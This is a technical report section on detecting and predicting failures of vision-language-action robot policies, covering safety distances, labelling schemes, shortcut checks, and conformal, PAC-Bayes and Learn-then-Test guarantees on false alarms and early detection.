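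Some sudden events follow a slower build-up that even a smoothed score can detect. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, a two-armed robot handled cables in a data centre. The failure score was a world model's uncertainty about what would happen next, averaged over 50 readings with the most weight on recent ones. In one rollout, the robot started to unplug a cable that was already in place, fumbled the connector and dropped it. The score rose quickly while the grippers still held the cable. It also rose during three harmless grasp attempts that the robot abandoned, so a rise alone did not reliably predict a drop.

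The monitor correctly classified 95% of failed rollouts and 88% of successful ones, averaged over 32 ways of dividing the calibration data. But the test had only nine failures and seven successes, and a technician steered the robot remotely. It remains uncertain whether a learned policy gives similar warning before it drops something.

### Response time and safety distance

For a person near a robot, a delay translates directly into distance. ISO 13855, an international standard for machine safety, sets how far a protective device such as a light curtain must be from a hazard. The basic rule is

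S = K × T + C,

where S is the minimum distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches and T is the total time from detection until the machine has stopped. C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can reach past the device before it responds.

At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, each extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 16 cm to the required distance. The table applies the same conversion to delays from this and earlier sections.

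| Source of delay | Time | Added distance at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing VLA-FAIL's scores alongside X-VLA | 0.003 s | 0.5 cm |
| Computing one X-VLA action chunk with those scores | 0.139 s | 22 cm |
| Waiting one policy step for the next image | 0.4 s | 64 cm |
| Six further steps of smoothing | 2.4 s | 3.8 m |
| Waiting for GPT-4o's answer | 14 s | 22 m |

Smoothing adds far more distance than a lightweight monitor's computing time does, and a vision-language model running in the cloud would require a safety zone larger than most rooms.

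A more basic problem is that this rule requires T to be the longest time that the system can take, and a learned monitor has no such maximum. If it detects 99% of dangerous movements after 0.1 seconds and misses the other 1%, no distance is large enough for the ones it misses. Conformal calibration does not help, because it does not limit misses.

This is why engineers usually rely on certified stops and force limits to protect people. A light curtain stops the machine whenever something interrupts its beams, whatever the policy is doing. Engineers can test each part of this system, measure how long the machine takes to stop and add duplicate circuits in case one fails. A force limit caps how hard the arm can push, which reduces the harm of a collision even if no camera or network detects it. The limit acts in the motor controller, which runs many times faster than the policy. *VLA-FAIL*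 itself cautions against relying solely on the monitor's predictions for safety when a robot works around people.

These protections cover only some severe failures. A force limit that is safe for a person's arm may still allow the gripper to crush an egg. A light curtain cannot detect that the robot has picked up the wrong medicine, and stopping the arm doesn't save a mug that is already slipping. A learned monitor is most useful for such failures, because their danger depends on what the objects are and what the task requires. For contact with people, the monitor can add a warning but should not replace the stop.

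### Detecting a bad grip from inside the hand

Cameras often show a bad grip only once the object moves, while sensors in the hand can register it earlier. *Early Failure Detection in Humanoid Manipulation*, by Nefzer and Asfour, compares three kinds of sensor on the humanoid robot ARMAR-DE. The robot grasped and lifted unknown objects from cluttered scenes 165 times. Encoders measured how far the fingers had bent, a wrist sensor measured force, and a palm sensor measured the distance to the object. All three recorded about ten times per second, four times as often as a policy with 0.4-second steps.

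The researchers trained decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no rules, to distinguish failed from successful attempts. They tried readings from different moments between the start of the reach and the end of the lift. The table gives each sensor's best accuracy and the moment that produced it.

| Sensor | Best accuracy | Share of the movement completed |
|---|---|---|
| Finger encoders | 97.0% | 50% |
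| Palm distance | 84.8% | 55% |
| Wrist force | 93.9% | 75% |
| All combined | 93.9% | 35% |

Finger positions are a sensible clue because fingers that close further than expected may have missed the object. The wrist sensor's signal is probably clearest later, during the lift, because it depends on the object's weight.

The ranking is less certain than the percentages suggest. The test set had only 33 attempts, a fifth of the data, so accuracies of 97.0% and 93.9% correspond to 32 and 31 correct answers. Nefzer and Asfour also chose the best moment for each sensor by its accuracy on those same attempts, which favours results that were partly luck. They do not report separate false-alarm and detection rates. The study suggests that hand sensors can reveal a bad grasp halfway through the movement, but it gives no times in seconds, so it does not show how much time would remain to put the object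 down.

### Measuring harm instead of task failure

Most of the robot tests in this report label a rollout by whether the task succeeded, so a robot that knocks over a glass of water and then puts the plate in the right place counts as successful. If the monitor raised an alarm when the arm hit the glass, that would count as a false alarm.

Separate labels for harm would solve this. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) takes a step in that direction with a simulated benchmark for physical and semantic safety, including avoiding collisions and understanding what makes an action unsafe, although it tests policies rather than monitors. It found a clear gap between doing tasks robustly and doing them safely, so task success is a poor substitute for a record of harm. More varied training data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

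The benchmark can't yet be used to measure whether an alarm would come in time, because detailed labelling of unsafe events is still future work and there is no marked moment from which to measure a delay. It also does not fully reproduce real contact forces, hardware delays or unpredictable people, which matter most in sudden failures. The off-road driving study by Kang and Seo marked when continuing became unsafe, but comparable labels for robot arms remain scarce.

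### Dividing the false-alarm level

A monitor for both kinds of failure can have two channels. Suppose a fast channel stops the arm after a single very high score, and a slow channel calls a person once weak evidence has built up. Let α_fast and α_slow be their false-alarm targets. The chance that at least one channel raises a false alarm in a successful rollout is then at most

α_fast + α_slow.

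This holds regardless of how the two scores depend on each other, so an operator who accepts a total of α can split it between the channels in any proportion, such as 5% each when α = 10%. The same successful rollouts can calibrate both channels.

The sum of the two false alarm rates overstates the combined rate if both channels tend to raise false alarms in the same rollouts. In practice the overlap can be small. In VLA-FAIL's drawer task with π0.5, the consistency score raised false alarms in 25% of successful rollouts and the feature distance in 12%. The combined rate was 33%, 4 points below the sum. In Sentinel's box-closing test, rates of 6% and 9% gave a combined rate of 13%. The drawer rates are also far above the 5% target for each score, so dividing α between the scores does not ensure that the measured rates add up to α.

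An equal division is rarely the best one. In the Gaussian example with 100 steps per rollout, if a sudden failure raises the fast channel's score by 2 standard deviations, a one-step threshold catches 41% of such failures within five steps at a 5% target and 51% at a 9% target. Raising the fast channel's target to 9% means lowering the slow channel's from 5% to 1%. If the slow channel uses CUSUM and drift raises its score by 1 standard deviation, the delay given by log(T/α)/D rises from 15.2 to 18.4 steps. The operator therefore catches ten more of every hundred sudden failures in time, but the alarm for a stalled robot comes 1.3 seconds later at 0.4 seconds per step.

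The main argument for separate false-alarm levels is that some false alarms are more disruptive than others. A fast channel may only pause the arm for 2 seconds, while a slow one may call a person who needs 2 minutes to check. In 1,000 successful rollouts, false pauses at a 10% rate add up to 200 seconds, while false calls at a 2% rate take 2,400 seconds. A single limit on all false alarms would count a pause and a call equally, and could therefore make the fast channel too reluctant to raise an alarm in time to prevent an accident.

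However, separate levels need more data. A 5% target for one channel requires at least 19 successful rollouts, but two channels with 2.5% each require 39. The 1% target in the example above requires 99, which is more than most real-robot studies have collected. A vision-language model that answers only "ok" or "failure" also has no threshold to adjust. An operator can measure how often it is wrong but can't set that rate to 2% unless the monitor turns the answers into a score, for instance by counting consecutive "failure" answers.

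Joint calibration avoids dividing α between the two channels. The monitor rescales both scores to a common range, using separate rollouts, and takes the larger one at each step. Conformal calibration then sets a single threshold for this combined score. This bounds the total false-alarm rate at α and needs only 19 rollouts for a 5% target, but the operator can no longer choose which channel produces the false alarms. If harmless hesitation sometimes causes very high peaks in the slow score, those peaks will raise the common threshold and delay the fast channel's alarms too.

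Joint calibration makes sense when rollouts are scarce and every alarm leads to the same response. If the fast channel triggers a brief pause and the slow one calls a person, separate false-alarm levels are worth the extra rollouts, because the operator can then accept frequent pauses without accepting frequent calls.

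## What predicting a failure requires beyond detecting it

To predict a failure, a monitor must raise an alarm before anything has visibly gone wrong. It can do this only if something it can measure already differs between rollouts that are about to fail and rollouts that are not. Training must link that difference to failure, and the monitor's score must respond to it in time. Even then, an early alarm may be luck, or the monitor may flag every attempt at a difficult task, so the evaluation has to rule out both.

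### Three targets called prediction

Researchers use "prediction" for three targets. The first is whether the rollout will end in failure if the policy continues. The second is whether a failure will occur within the next k steps. The third is raising an alarm at or before the onset of failure, and the early detection rate measures how often this happens.

The badly gripped mug from earlier shows how these targets can give different results. The gripper closes on the rim at step 8, the mug tilts at step 35 (the onset), and the rollout reaches its limit at step 60. The table shows the results for three possible alarms, with k = 15.

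| Alarm | Final outcome | Failure within 15 steps | Alarm before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | correct | wrong, the failure is 30 steps away | early |
| Step 25 | correct | correct | early |
| Step 45 | correct | wrong, the failure has already begun | late |

In an episode that eventually fails, whether a low failure score at step 5 is correct depends on the prediction target. The score is wrong if the target is the final outcome, but correct if the target is failure within the next 15 steps. If the target is an alarm before the failure begins, the score is neither correct nor wrong, because the monitor still has 30 steps to raise the alarm.

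The alarm at step 5 comes before the robot has touched the mug. It might reflect a real warning sign, such as an arm approaching at a poor angle. But a monitor that raised an alarm at step 5 of every rollout would get the same three verdicts here, and only its false alarms in successful rollouts would show that it wasn't predicting failure.

### The limit set by chance

Some failures depend on chance at the moment of contact. Suppose a robot tries to pick up a smooth bottle, and the bottle slips 30% of the time because of tiny differences in how the fingers touch it. If all rollouts look the same until contact, a monitor cannot distinguish future failures from future successes before then. If it raises an alarm before contact in 10% of the failures, it will also do so in about 10% of the successes, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

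Often a sign only partly predicts failure. Suppose that in 1,000 rollouts, half approach the bottle at a good angle and drop it 10% of the time, and half approach at a bad angle and drop it 50% of the time. A monitor that measures the angle perfectly and raises an alarm at every bad approach catches 250 of the 300 failures, but it also raises false alarms in 250 of the 700 successes. If its false-alarm rate is limited to 5%, it can raise only 35 false alarms. Half of the bad approaches fail, so it also raises about 35 correct alarms and catches about 12% of the failures. A better network can't improve on this without information that distinguishes the bad approaches that will fail from those that will succeed.

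The same count works for any monitor. Let r be the share of rollouts that fail, α the false-alarm rate, and p the average failure probability under the policy at the moments when the monitor raises its alarms. For every false alarm there are on average p/(1 − p) true ones, so

detection rate = α × p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r.

For the bottle, this gives 0.05 × 1 × 0.7/0.3, or 12%. To catch 80% of the failures before contact at the same false-alarm rate, p would have to be 87%, so the policy would have to be almost bound to fail while everything still looked normal. That can happen when a robot has misread its instruction and is moving smoothly towards the wrong object, but not when the outcome depends on how a fingertip lands.

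More information can raise this limit. When a policy samples an action chunk at random, a monitor can remove the uncertainty about that sample by reading the chunk before the robot executes it. A sensor in the hand may distinguish grasps that look identical to a camera. Even with this information, no monitor can predict chance events that have not yet had any measurable effect.

### Training on the steps before a failure

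When a sign does exist, the training labels determine whether the monitor learns it. VLA-TuG tests the hypothesis that the steps after a failure teach a detector what a failed scene looks like and distract it from what comes before. It trains the same network with four labelling schemes. For the mug, with its onset at step 35 and a window of 2.4 seconds (6 steps), the labels would be as follows.

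| Scheme | Steps labelled as failing | Steps labelled as normal | Steps left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before the onset | 1 to 35 | none | 36 to 60 |
| Window before the onset | 29 to 35 | 1 to 28 | 36 to 60 |
| Window and everything after | 29 to 60 | 1 to 28 | none |
| Whole rollout | 1 to 60 | none | none |

All four schemes label every step of a successful rollout as normal. VLA-TuG uses the first and *SAFE* uses the last. The next table gives the early-detection area on unseen tasks in LIBERO-X, the study's largest benchmark, where random alarms score 20%. The unseen tasks are of a familiar kind, combine familiar elements in new ways, or need a skill missing from the training data.

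| Scheme | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before the onset | 40.2% | 47.0% | 39.0% |
| Window before the onset | 39.9% | 36.6% | 25.5% |
| Window and everything after | 31.3% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| Whole rollout | 38.4% | 31.3% | 21.6% |

The first and last schemes differ only in the steps after the onset, so comparing them tests the researchers' suspicion directly. Leaving those steps out raised the area by 17 points on new skills and by 16 to 19 points on seen tasks, but by less than 2 points on new tasks of a familiar kind. On LIBERO's ten long tasks with π0.5, labelling the whole rollout did slightly better, but the results varied too much between test splits to rank the two schemes.

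The gain probably arises because a failed scene is easy to recognize, so a network trained on it gives its highest scores after the mistake. Those late alarms don't increase the early-detection area. The result supports this labelling for early warning, but a monitor that only has to detect a frozen robot might do better if its training included the later steps.

It is less clear why labelling everything before the onset beats labelling only the last 2.4 seconds. The warning signs may appear earlier than that. But labelling step 1 of a failed rollout "failing" also rewards the network for recognizing tasks at which the policy often fails. The gap is only 0.3 points on new tasks, compared with about 20 on seen ones, which fits the second explanation. The gaps of 10 and 14 points on new combinations and new skills fit it less well, although even unfamiliar tasks can look hard. The VLA-TuG study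 has no baseline that is given only the task and the elapsed time, so it can't show which explanation is right.

VLA-TuG also predicts which type of failure will occur. At the first alarm on unseen LIBERO-X tasks, its top prediction was correct 20 to 26% of the time, averaged over failure types, compared with 14% for always naming the most common type. An alarm based on general difficulty alone would not contain this information. However, the task itself narrows the possible failures, since a robot can fail to press a button only in tasks that have one, so this is weak evidence that the monitor detects specific mistakes in advance.

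### Learning the policy's chance of success

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) evaluates whether forecasts of the final outcome are correct as probabilities. It uses the Brier score, the average of (f − y)², where f is the forecast chance of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If a policy succeeds 70% of the time from some point, the expected score of a forecast f is 0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f², which is smallest at f = 0.7, where it equals 0.21.

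The best forecast f at every step is provably the policy's own chance of success, given everything observed so far. The ideal failure score for this target, 1 − f, is therefore the policy's probability of failure. The remaining 0.21 is due to chance, which no forecast can remove.

The usual way to train such a forecast is to compare it at every step with the final outcome. Temporal-difference training, a standard method from reinforcement learning, compares it with the forecast one step later. If hₜ is everything observed up to step t, and T is the last step, the loss at each step is

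- (f(hₜ) − f⁻(hₜ₊₁))² for t < T
- (f(h_T) − y)² for t = T.

Here f⁻ is an older copy of the network. If G(θ) is the sum of these losses over a rollout, each update changes the network's weights θ by

θ ← θ − η∇G(θ),

where η is a small step size and ∇G(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The older copy stays fixed during the update, so each forecast moves towards the later one and not the other way round. From time to time, the current weights replace the old ones.

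Suppose 50 training rollouts pass through the same awkward grasp and 10 of them succeed, so the forecast probability of success there is 0.2. One of the successful rollouts reached the grasp by a route that no other rollout took. Training on outcomes pulls the forecast for that route towards 1, because its only rollout succeeded. Temporal-difference training pulls it towards the forecast at the grasp, 0.2, which is based on all 50 outcomes. But if the forecast at the grasp is wrong, the error spreads back to earlier steps.

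The most informative test used SAFE's real-robot data, where every task has as many successes as failures, so a constant forecast of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. On unseen tasks, the recurrent version of SAFE's detector scored 0.288, worse than the constant forecast. Temporal-difference training on the same features lowered its Brier score to 0.215 and raised its AUC from 57% to 68%.

The results in simulation were mixed. With π0 on unseen LIBERO tasks, the new training cut the recurrent detector's Brier score from 0.172 to 0.097 and raised its AUC from 65% to 83%. With OpenVLA, the Brier score improved from 0.255 to 0.218, but the AUC fell from 69% to 65%. The two measures can move in opposite directions because less extreme probabilities can improve the Brier score without improving how well the detector ranks failures. With π0-FAST, the Brier score got slightly worse. At the start of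 a rollout, the new forecasts were about as good as those trained on outcomes, and most of their advantage appeared later, so the training improved outcome forecasts without clearly providing earlier warnings.

One experiment suggests that the forecasts reflect more than the difficulty of the task. At each step, OpenVLA proposed ten actions, a simulator computed the result of each, and the robot took the one with the best forecast. On three unseen tasks, the success rate reached 55%, compared with 50% when the forecasts came from outcome training, and both beat the unmodified policy. All ten candidates belong to the same task, so recognizing a hard task can't help choose among them, and the forecasts must have distinguished better actions from worse ones in the same situation.

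### Reading the expected next scene

*Foresight* also predicts the final outcome, but its detector uses information about the near future. A world model predicts the latent state that the policy's next action chunk will lead to, and the detector takes only these predictions as input, in sequence. If a planned chunk would knock over a cup, the predicted latent could show this before the arm moves. The world model predicts only one chunk ahead, so any warning about later steps has to come from what the detector learned from past outcomes.

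*Foresight* labels every training step with the outcome of its rollout and gives extra weight to early detection. Its largest gain in balanced accuracy came on four household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark in which successful rollouts lasted 8,557 simulator steps on average. Its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 64% for the best other method. The gap in AUC was smaller, 76% compared with 72%. *Foresight* tried several false-alarm targets and reported the one with the best balanced accuracy, so an operator who has to choose a target in advance should expect somewhat lower balanced accuracy. Neither balanced accuracy nor AUC measures whether the alarms came before the mistake.

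On real robots, a version of Foresight that scored each moment separately did little better than chance, while versions with a memory of earlier steps reached AUCs of around 90%. Memory may have improved the results because it helps a detector follow a task's progress. But it also lets a detector count steps, and the main version's input already includes the step number. Comparing these versions with a detector that only tracks time would show how much of the gain comes from elapsed time.

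### Looking for failure within the next few steps

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) uses the k-step target. Mahato and Ren covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate on five LIBERO tasks from 57% to 17%. They used simulator rules to log a failure when the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped one, or made almost no progress for 25 steps. If a failed rollout triggered none of these rules, they set its failure time to the time limit.

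Their monitor is linear, meaning it multiplies each of the policy's internal features by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They trained it to separate steps in a window within 20 steps of the logged failure from steps more than 60 steps before the failure and steps in successful rollouts. For testing, they narrowed the window to 15 steps. Within failed rollouts, a step in the window scored higher than one outside it 97.2% of the time. For a score based on how much the actions changed when the image shifted slightly, the figure was 49.6%, which is chance. Because every rollout in this comparison failed, a monitor gains little by recognizing tasks that usually fail.

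The 97.2% is still not evidence that the monitor would work on new rollouts. The test reused the training data's tasks, starting positions and random seed, which probably made many test rollouts closely resemble training ones. Mahato and Ren conclude only that the features separate the steps in hindsight. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, and did not retrain the monitor, the figure fell to 68.9%.

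Elapsed time may also contribute, because steps just before a failure tend to come late in a rollout. If the failure time is the time limit, a score based only on elapsed time would rank every step in the window above every earlier one. The rule for stalled robots can fire only after 25 steps without progress, so the 15 steps before it fires are already part of the stall. A high score in those steps is detection of a failure that has already begun, even though it counts as a prediction in the evaluation.

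Mahato and Ren also turned the score into warnings, using a threshold that 5% of steps exceeded when the camera view was clear. On those same rollouts, the monitor gave 3.3 warnings per rollout. Some may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 rollouts even with a clear view. In another test, the view was partly covered and each warning briefly froze the robot. Warnings there came an average of 182 steps before the logged failure, although the monitor was trained to recognize failures at most 20 steps away. A warning that early looks excellent if it only has to come before the failure begins, but it is wrong as a prediction that the robot will fail within 20 steps.

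### Recognizing hard tasks

A monitor can get a high early detection rate without picking up any sign of a mistake. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at hard tasks and fails 80% of them, and makes 1,000 attempts at easy tasks and fails 10%. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every hard task catches 800 of the 900 failures (89%) and raises false alarms in 200 of the 1,100 successes (18%). Every true alarm comes before the onset of failure. But the monitor either always raises an alarm for a given task or never does, so it can't distinguish successful attempts at that task from failed ones.

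Its forecasts are still useful before the robot starts, when an operator could give the hard tasks to a person. But they don't show when to intervene in an attempt already under way.

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) show how strong this shortcut can be. They ran OpenVLA 1,400 times on ten simulated tasks, each altered in one of seven ways, such as a moved camera, different lighting or a reworded instruction. Before the first action, a classifier uses the image and the instruction to identify the type of alteration. From the tenth action on, a second model predicts the final outcome using the identified type, the robot's movements so far and the average of the policy's internal features. They tested the models on each task after training them on the other nine. The table shows how well different inputs predicted the outcome after 60 actions, in runs of up to 220.

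| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Type of alteration only | 67.4% |
| Movements only | 77.6% |
| Type and movements | 79.1% |
| Type and internal features | 83.4% |
| All three | 85.0% |

The policy failed in 27.5% of rollouts with a changed layout and 77.5% of those with a changed camera, so the type of change alone is a useful predictor of failure. With a threshold of 0.5, the type-only model flagged 59% of failures and 25% of successes. It could have raised all these alarms at the first step because it used no information about what the robot did.

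If such a monitor reached other false-alarm rates by adding or dropping alarms at random, its early-detection area would be about 42%. VLA-TuG's area on unseen LIBERO-X tasks was 39 to 47%. The two benchmarks differ too much to compare these figures directly, but an area in this range doesn't by itself show that a monitor detects mistakes in advance.

Adding the robot's behaviour raised the AUC from 67.4%, using the type alone, to 85.0%. Episode length can't explain this gain, because all 1,400 rollouts were still running after 60 actions. With all inputs, the AUC was 68.5% after 10 actions, hardly better than with the type alone, and 76.8% after 30, so most of the useful evidence appeared during the attempt. Without onset labels, we can't tell how many of the failures had already begun by action 60.

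Evaluating a forecast at only one step also hides false alarms. After 60 actions, 12.5% of the rollouts that later succeeded had a score above 0.5, but 50.7% had been above it at some point. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first crossing would have interrupted about half of the successful rollouts.

### Checks that expose the shortcuts

A simple baseline for comparison uses only the task and the elapsed time. At each step, it takes the training rollouts of the same task that were still running and outputs the share that went on to fail. Elapsed time alone can be very informative. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 46% of the rollouts still running after 60 actions failed, rising to 74% after 120 and 96% after 160. For an unseen task, the baseline could use the first image and the instruction instead of the task's name. If a monitor can't beat this baseline at the same false-alarm rate, the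 results don't show that it uses the robot's behaviour.

Another check is to compute the AUC for each task separately and average the results. A monitor that only recognizes hard tasks scores 50% on this measure, however good its pooled result. The check requires both successes and failures for every task, so researchers may have to collect extra rollouts of tasks that the policy nearly always completes. Zhu and colleagues found that using the type of alteration gave better predictions than movements alone within seven of ten tasks. They also found that adding the instruction to a model's movement data reduced its AUC on held-out tasks from 77.5% to 65.7%, probably because the model learned how difficult the nine training tasks were, which didn't help it with the tenth.

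Comparing alarm times with failure onsets shows whether the alarms are early, but a monitor that always raises its alarm at step 1 also passes this test. Swapping the onsets between failed rollouts of the same task would expose such a monitor. Suppose three failures begin at steps 10, 30 and 50, and a monitor raises its alarms at steps 7, 27 and 47, each 3 steps early. If the swap pairs the same alarms with onsets at steps 30, 50 and 10, two are 23 steps early and one is 37 steps late. This change shows that the alarm times tracked the real onsets. A monitor that always raises its alarm at step 1 would be early for every failure both before and after the swap.

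The next table shows which of these checks appear in the main results of the five studies.

| Study | Target | Task or time baseline | Comparison within a task | Alarms compared with onsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG study | alarm before onset | no | no | yes, for each rollout |
| Zhu and colleagues | final outcome | type of alteration only | partly | no |
| Mahato and Ren | failure within 15 steps | no | partly, only within failed rollouts | with failure times logged by simulator rules |
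| Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | final outcome | constant forecast only | partly, through tasks with equal successes and failures | no |
| *Foresight* | final outcome | no | no | no |

Some of the missing checks would take little work. The VLA-TuG study released the labels and task splits for its 3,180 simulated rollouts, which are enough to test a baseline that uses only the task and the elapsed time, without any new rollouts. Comparing VLA-TuG with this baseline would show how much of its early detection comes from the robot's behaviour.

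## Guaranteeing early detection as well as few false alarms

A bound on false alarms would be more useful with a second bound guaranteeing that the monitor catches at least a share β of failures at or before their onset. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* calibrates its monitor, VLA-TuG, to meet both bounds at once. The method abstains when the calibration data cannot support them.

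### What failed rollouts add

A bound on early detection requires failed rollouts with the onset of failure marked, because two monitors could give identical scores on every successful rollout even if one catches all failures early and the other catches none. Agia notes that the only alternative to failure data is to assume something about the unfamiliar situations a robot will meet.

Each failed rollout is summarized by its highest score up to the marked onset. The monitor catches the failure early if this score reaches the threshold.

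Conformal calibration can also use failed rollouts to guarantee a rate of early detection. Suppose an operator has nine failed rollouts, records the highest score each one reached before failure onset, and sets the threshold at the lowest of these nine scores. By the same ranking argument as for successes, a new failure from the same conditions has a one in ten chance of staying below the threshold until onset, so the early detection rate is 90% on average.

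*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to driver warnings and robot grasping. Its method needs only about 1/ε unsafe examples to keep the fraction of unsafe cases it misses at ε. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies it to moments that a person flags as unsafe. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot's state comes close enough to a flagged one. In all but a fraction ε of unsafe runs, on average, the alarm comes no later than the person would have stopped the robot.

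Neither method limits false alarms at the same time. Suppose a false-alarm target requires a threshold of at least 0.62, while an early-detection target requires one of at most 0.48. No threshold meets both targets, but an operator who calibrates for only one of them won't find out.

### Why a valid average can fail in a single run

Conformal guarantees hold only on average over calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate from a single set can easily exceed the target. With 80 successful rollouts and α = 10%, the maximum-score method sets its threshold at the 73rd smallest maximum, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 8/81, or 9.9%. The true rate varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution, a standard result that Feldman and colleagues also cite. In this example, an operator who calibrates once has a 45% chance of exceeding the 10% target, even though the guarantee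 is valid.

Luo and colleagues argue that an average guarantee can reassure a driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. Warnings could fail in many cars at once, because failures in different cars may be correlated.

A high-confidence guarantee limits the chance that an unlucky calibration set produces too low a threshold. In the example with 80 successes, using the 76th smallest maximum instead of the 73rd keeps the true false-alarm rate at or below 10% for 91% of calibration sets. The drawback is a higher threshold, which only four calibration successes exceed instead of seven.

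High confidence also requires more examples of failure. Luo and colleagues point out that catching 30 out of 30 dangerous situations does not prove that a monitor misses fewer than 5%. A monitor that misses exactly 5% would catch all 30 about 21% of the time.

### The PAC-Bayes forerunner

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), Farid, Snyder and colleagues had already bounded both missed failures and false alarms with high confidence. They counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came before the failure. Their method uses PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), so the bound holds for most training sets, not just on average.

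They train a probability distribution over the weights of a neural network and draw the failure predictor from it. Let P₀ be the distribution before the final training, P the distribution after it, N the number of training rollouts and c the accepted chance of a misleading training set. With probability at least 1 − c,

error on new rollouts ≤ error on training rollouts + √((KL + log(2√N / c)) / 2N).

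KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and P₀, so the bound gets looser as training moves P further from P₀. Even if KL is zero and c is 10%, the square root adds 16 percentage points with 100 rollouts and 2 points with 10,000. Another version of the bound weights misses and false alarms, which gives a separate limit for each.

Farid and colleagues could use that many rollouts because they trained in simulation. For a drone avoiding obstacles, they used 10,000 simulated environments to set P₀ and another 10,000 for the bound. In the harder of two settings, some obstacles were hidden behind others, and the policy crashed in 51% of flights. The bound on wrong predictions was 15.4%, and the measured rate in simulation was 12.5%. In 15 real flights, the predictor raised two false alarms and missed no crashes.

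In a mug-grasping test with a real robot arm, the predictor was wrong in 4 of 30 attempts with one policy. That is 13.3%, slightly above the bound of 13.0%, but 30 attempts are too few to tell whether the bound failed.

The drone took about 0.5 seconds to stop and received 20 images per second, so a useful alarm had to come at least ten images before the crash. This deadline depends on the fallback, as a point of no return does.

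### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs far fewer rollouts because it only chooses the settings of an already trained model. VLA-TuG uses this method to choose the alarm threshold from calibration rollouts that were not used to train the score.

1. List 181 candidate thresholds from almost 0 to almost 1.
2. For each threshold, count the false alarms among the successful rollouts and the early misses among the failed ones. An early miss is a failure with no alarm at or before its onset.
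3. Test the false-alarm target. If the true false-alarm rate were α, the number of false alarms would follow a binomial distribution. The p-value is the chance of getting as few as the observed number or fewer.
4. Test the early-detection target in the same way, using an early-miss rate of 1 − β.
5. Keep the larger of the two p-values, so that a threshold passes only if there is strong evidence for both targets.
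6. Compare this p-value with a limit that allows for the number of tests.
7. Among the thresholds that pass, choose the one with the highest early detection rate on the calibration data. If none passes, abstain.

Suppose the calibration set has 80 successes and 100 failures, and the targets are α = 20% and β = 35%. One threshold causes 6 false alarms and catches 55 failures early. The p-value is 0.0018 for the false-alarm target and less than 0.0001 for the early-detection target, so the larger is 0.0018.

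Whether 0.0018 is small enough depends on the correction for multiple tests. If each bad threshold had a 10% chance of passing, some of the 181 thresholds could pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides 10% by 181, which gives a limit of 0.00055, so this threshold would fail.

VLA-TuG uses fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in increasing order and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can accept a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one it tests. The chance of accepting any bad threshold is therefore no greater than the chance of wrongly accepting that first one.

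A single walk from the lowest threshold would usually stop immediately, because very low thresholds cause too many false alarms. VLA-TuG therefore starts 40 walks at different points and gives each a p-value limit of 10%/40, or 0.0025. The threshold in the example passes, but one with 7 false alarms would fail because its p-value would be 0.005.

The result is a 90% guarantee, meaning that at most 10% of calibration sets will lead the method to accept any threshold that violates either target. Abstentions count as correct, so if the method certifies a threshold for only half of all calibration sets, the guarantee still allows up to 20% of that half to yield a threshold that violates a target.

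### How many failures the guarantee needs

Certifying 90% early detection with 90% confidence takes at least 22 failures, and 22 are enough only if the monitor catches all of them early. If its true early detection rate were only 90%, it would catch n failures out of n early with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 10% at n = 22, where it is 9.8%. If the policy fails one time in five, collecting 22 failures takes about 110 rollouts.

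This count applies to one threshold chosen before looking at the calibration data. With VLA-TuG's limit of 0.0025 per walk, the minimum rises to 57. Each late or missed alarm raises it further.

| Late or missed alarms | Failures needed, one threshold chosen in advance | Rollouts if one in five fails | Failures needed, VLA-TuG's limit | Rollouts if one in five fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 110 | 57 | 285 |
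| 1 | 38 | 190 | 79 | 395 |
| 2 | 52 | 260 | 98 | 490 |

A monitor that barely meets its target will rarely pass. Even one with a true early detection rate of 95% catches all 22 failures only 32% of the time, so an operator should plan to test on more than the minimum number of failures.

A calibration set can also contain too few successes to certify a low false-alarm rate. At VLA-TuG's limit, certifying a rate of 5% takes at least 117 successful rollouts without an alarm. Its calibration sets for LIBERO-X contain only 66 to 90 successes, along with 92 to 120 failures. Those for the real robot contain 12 to 14 successes, so the lowest false-alarm rate that could be certified is about 35%. The VLA-TuG study therefore reports no Learn-then-Test results for the real robot.

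Part of this penalty is avoidable. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe using a separate part of the data to decide which settings to test first. An operator who chose one promising threshold this way could test it at the full 10% limit. Fourteen successes without an alarm would then support a false-alarm target of about 15%.

### The probability that an alarm is real

Bounds on both error rates also give a lower bound on the share of alarms that come from failing rollouts. Let r be the share of rollouts that fail. At least β × r of all rollouts are failures with an early alarm, and at most α × (1 − r) are successes with a false alarm. By Bayes' rule,

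probability that an alarm is real ≥ βr / (βr + α(1 − r)).

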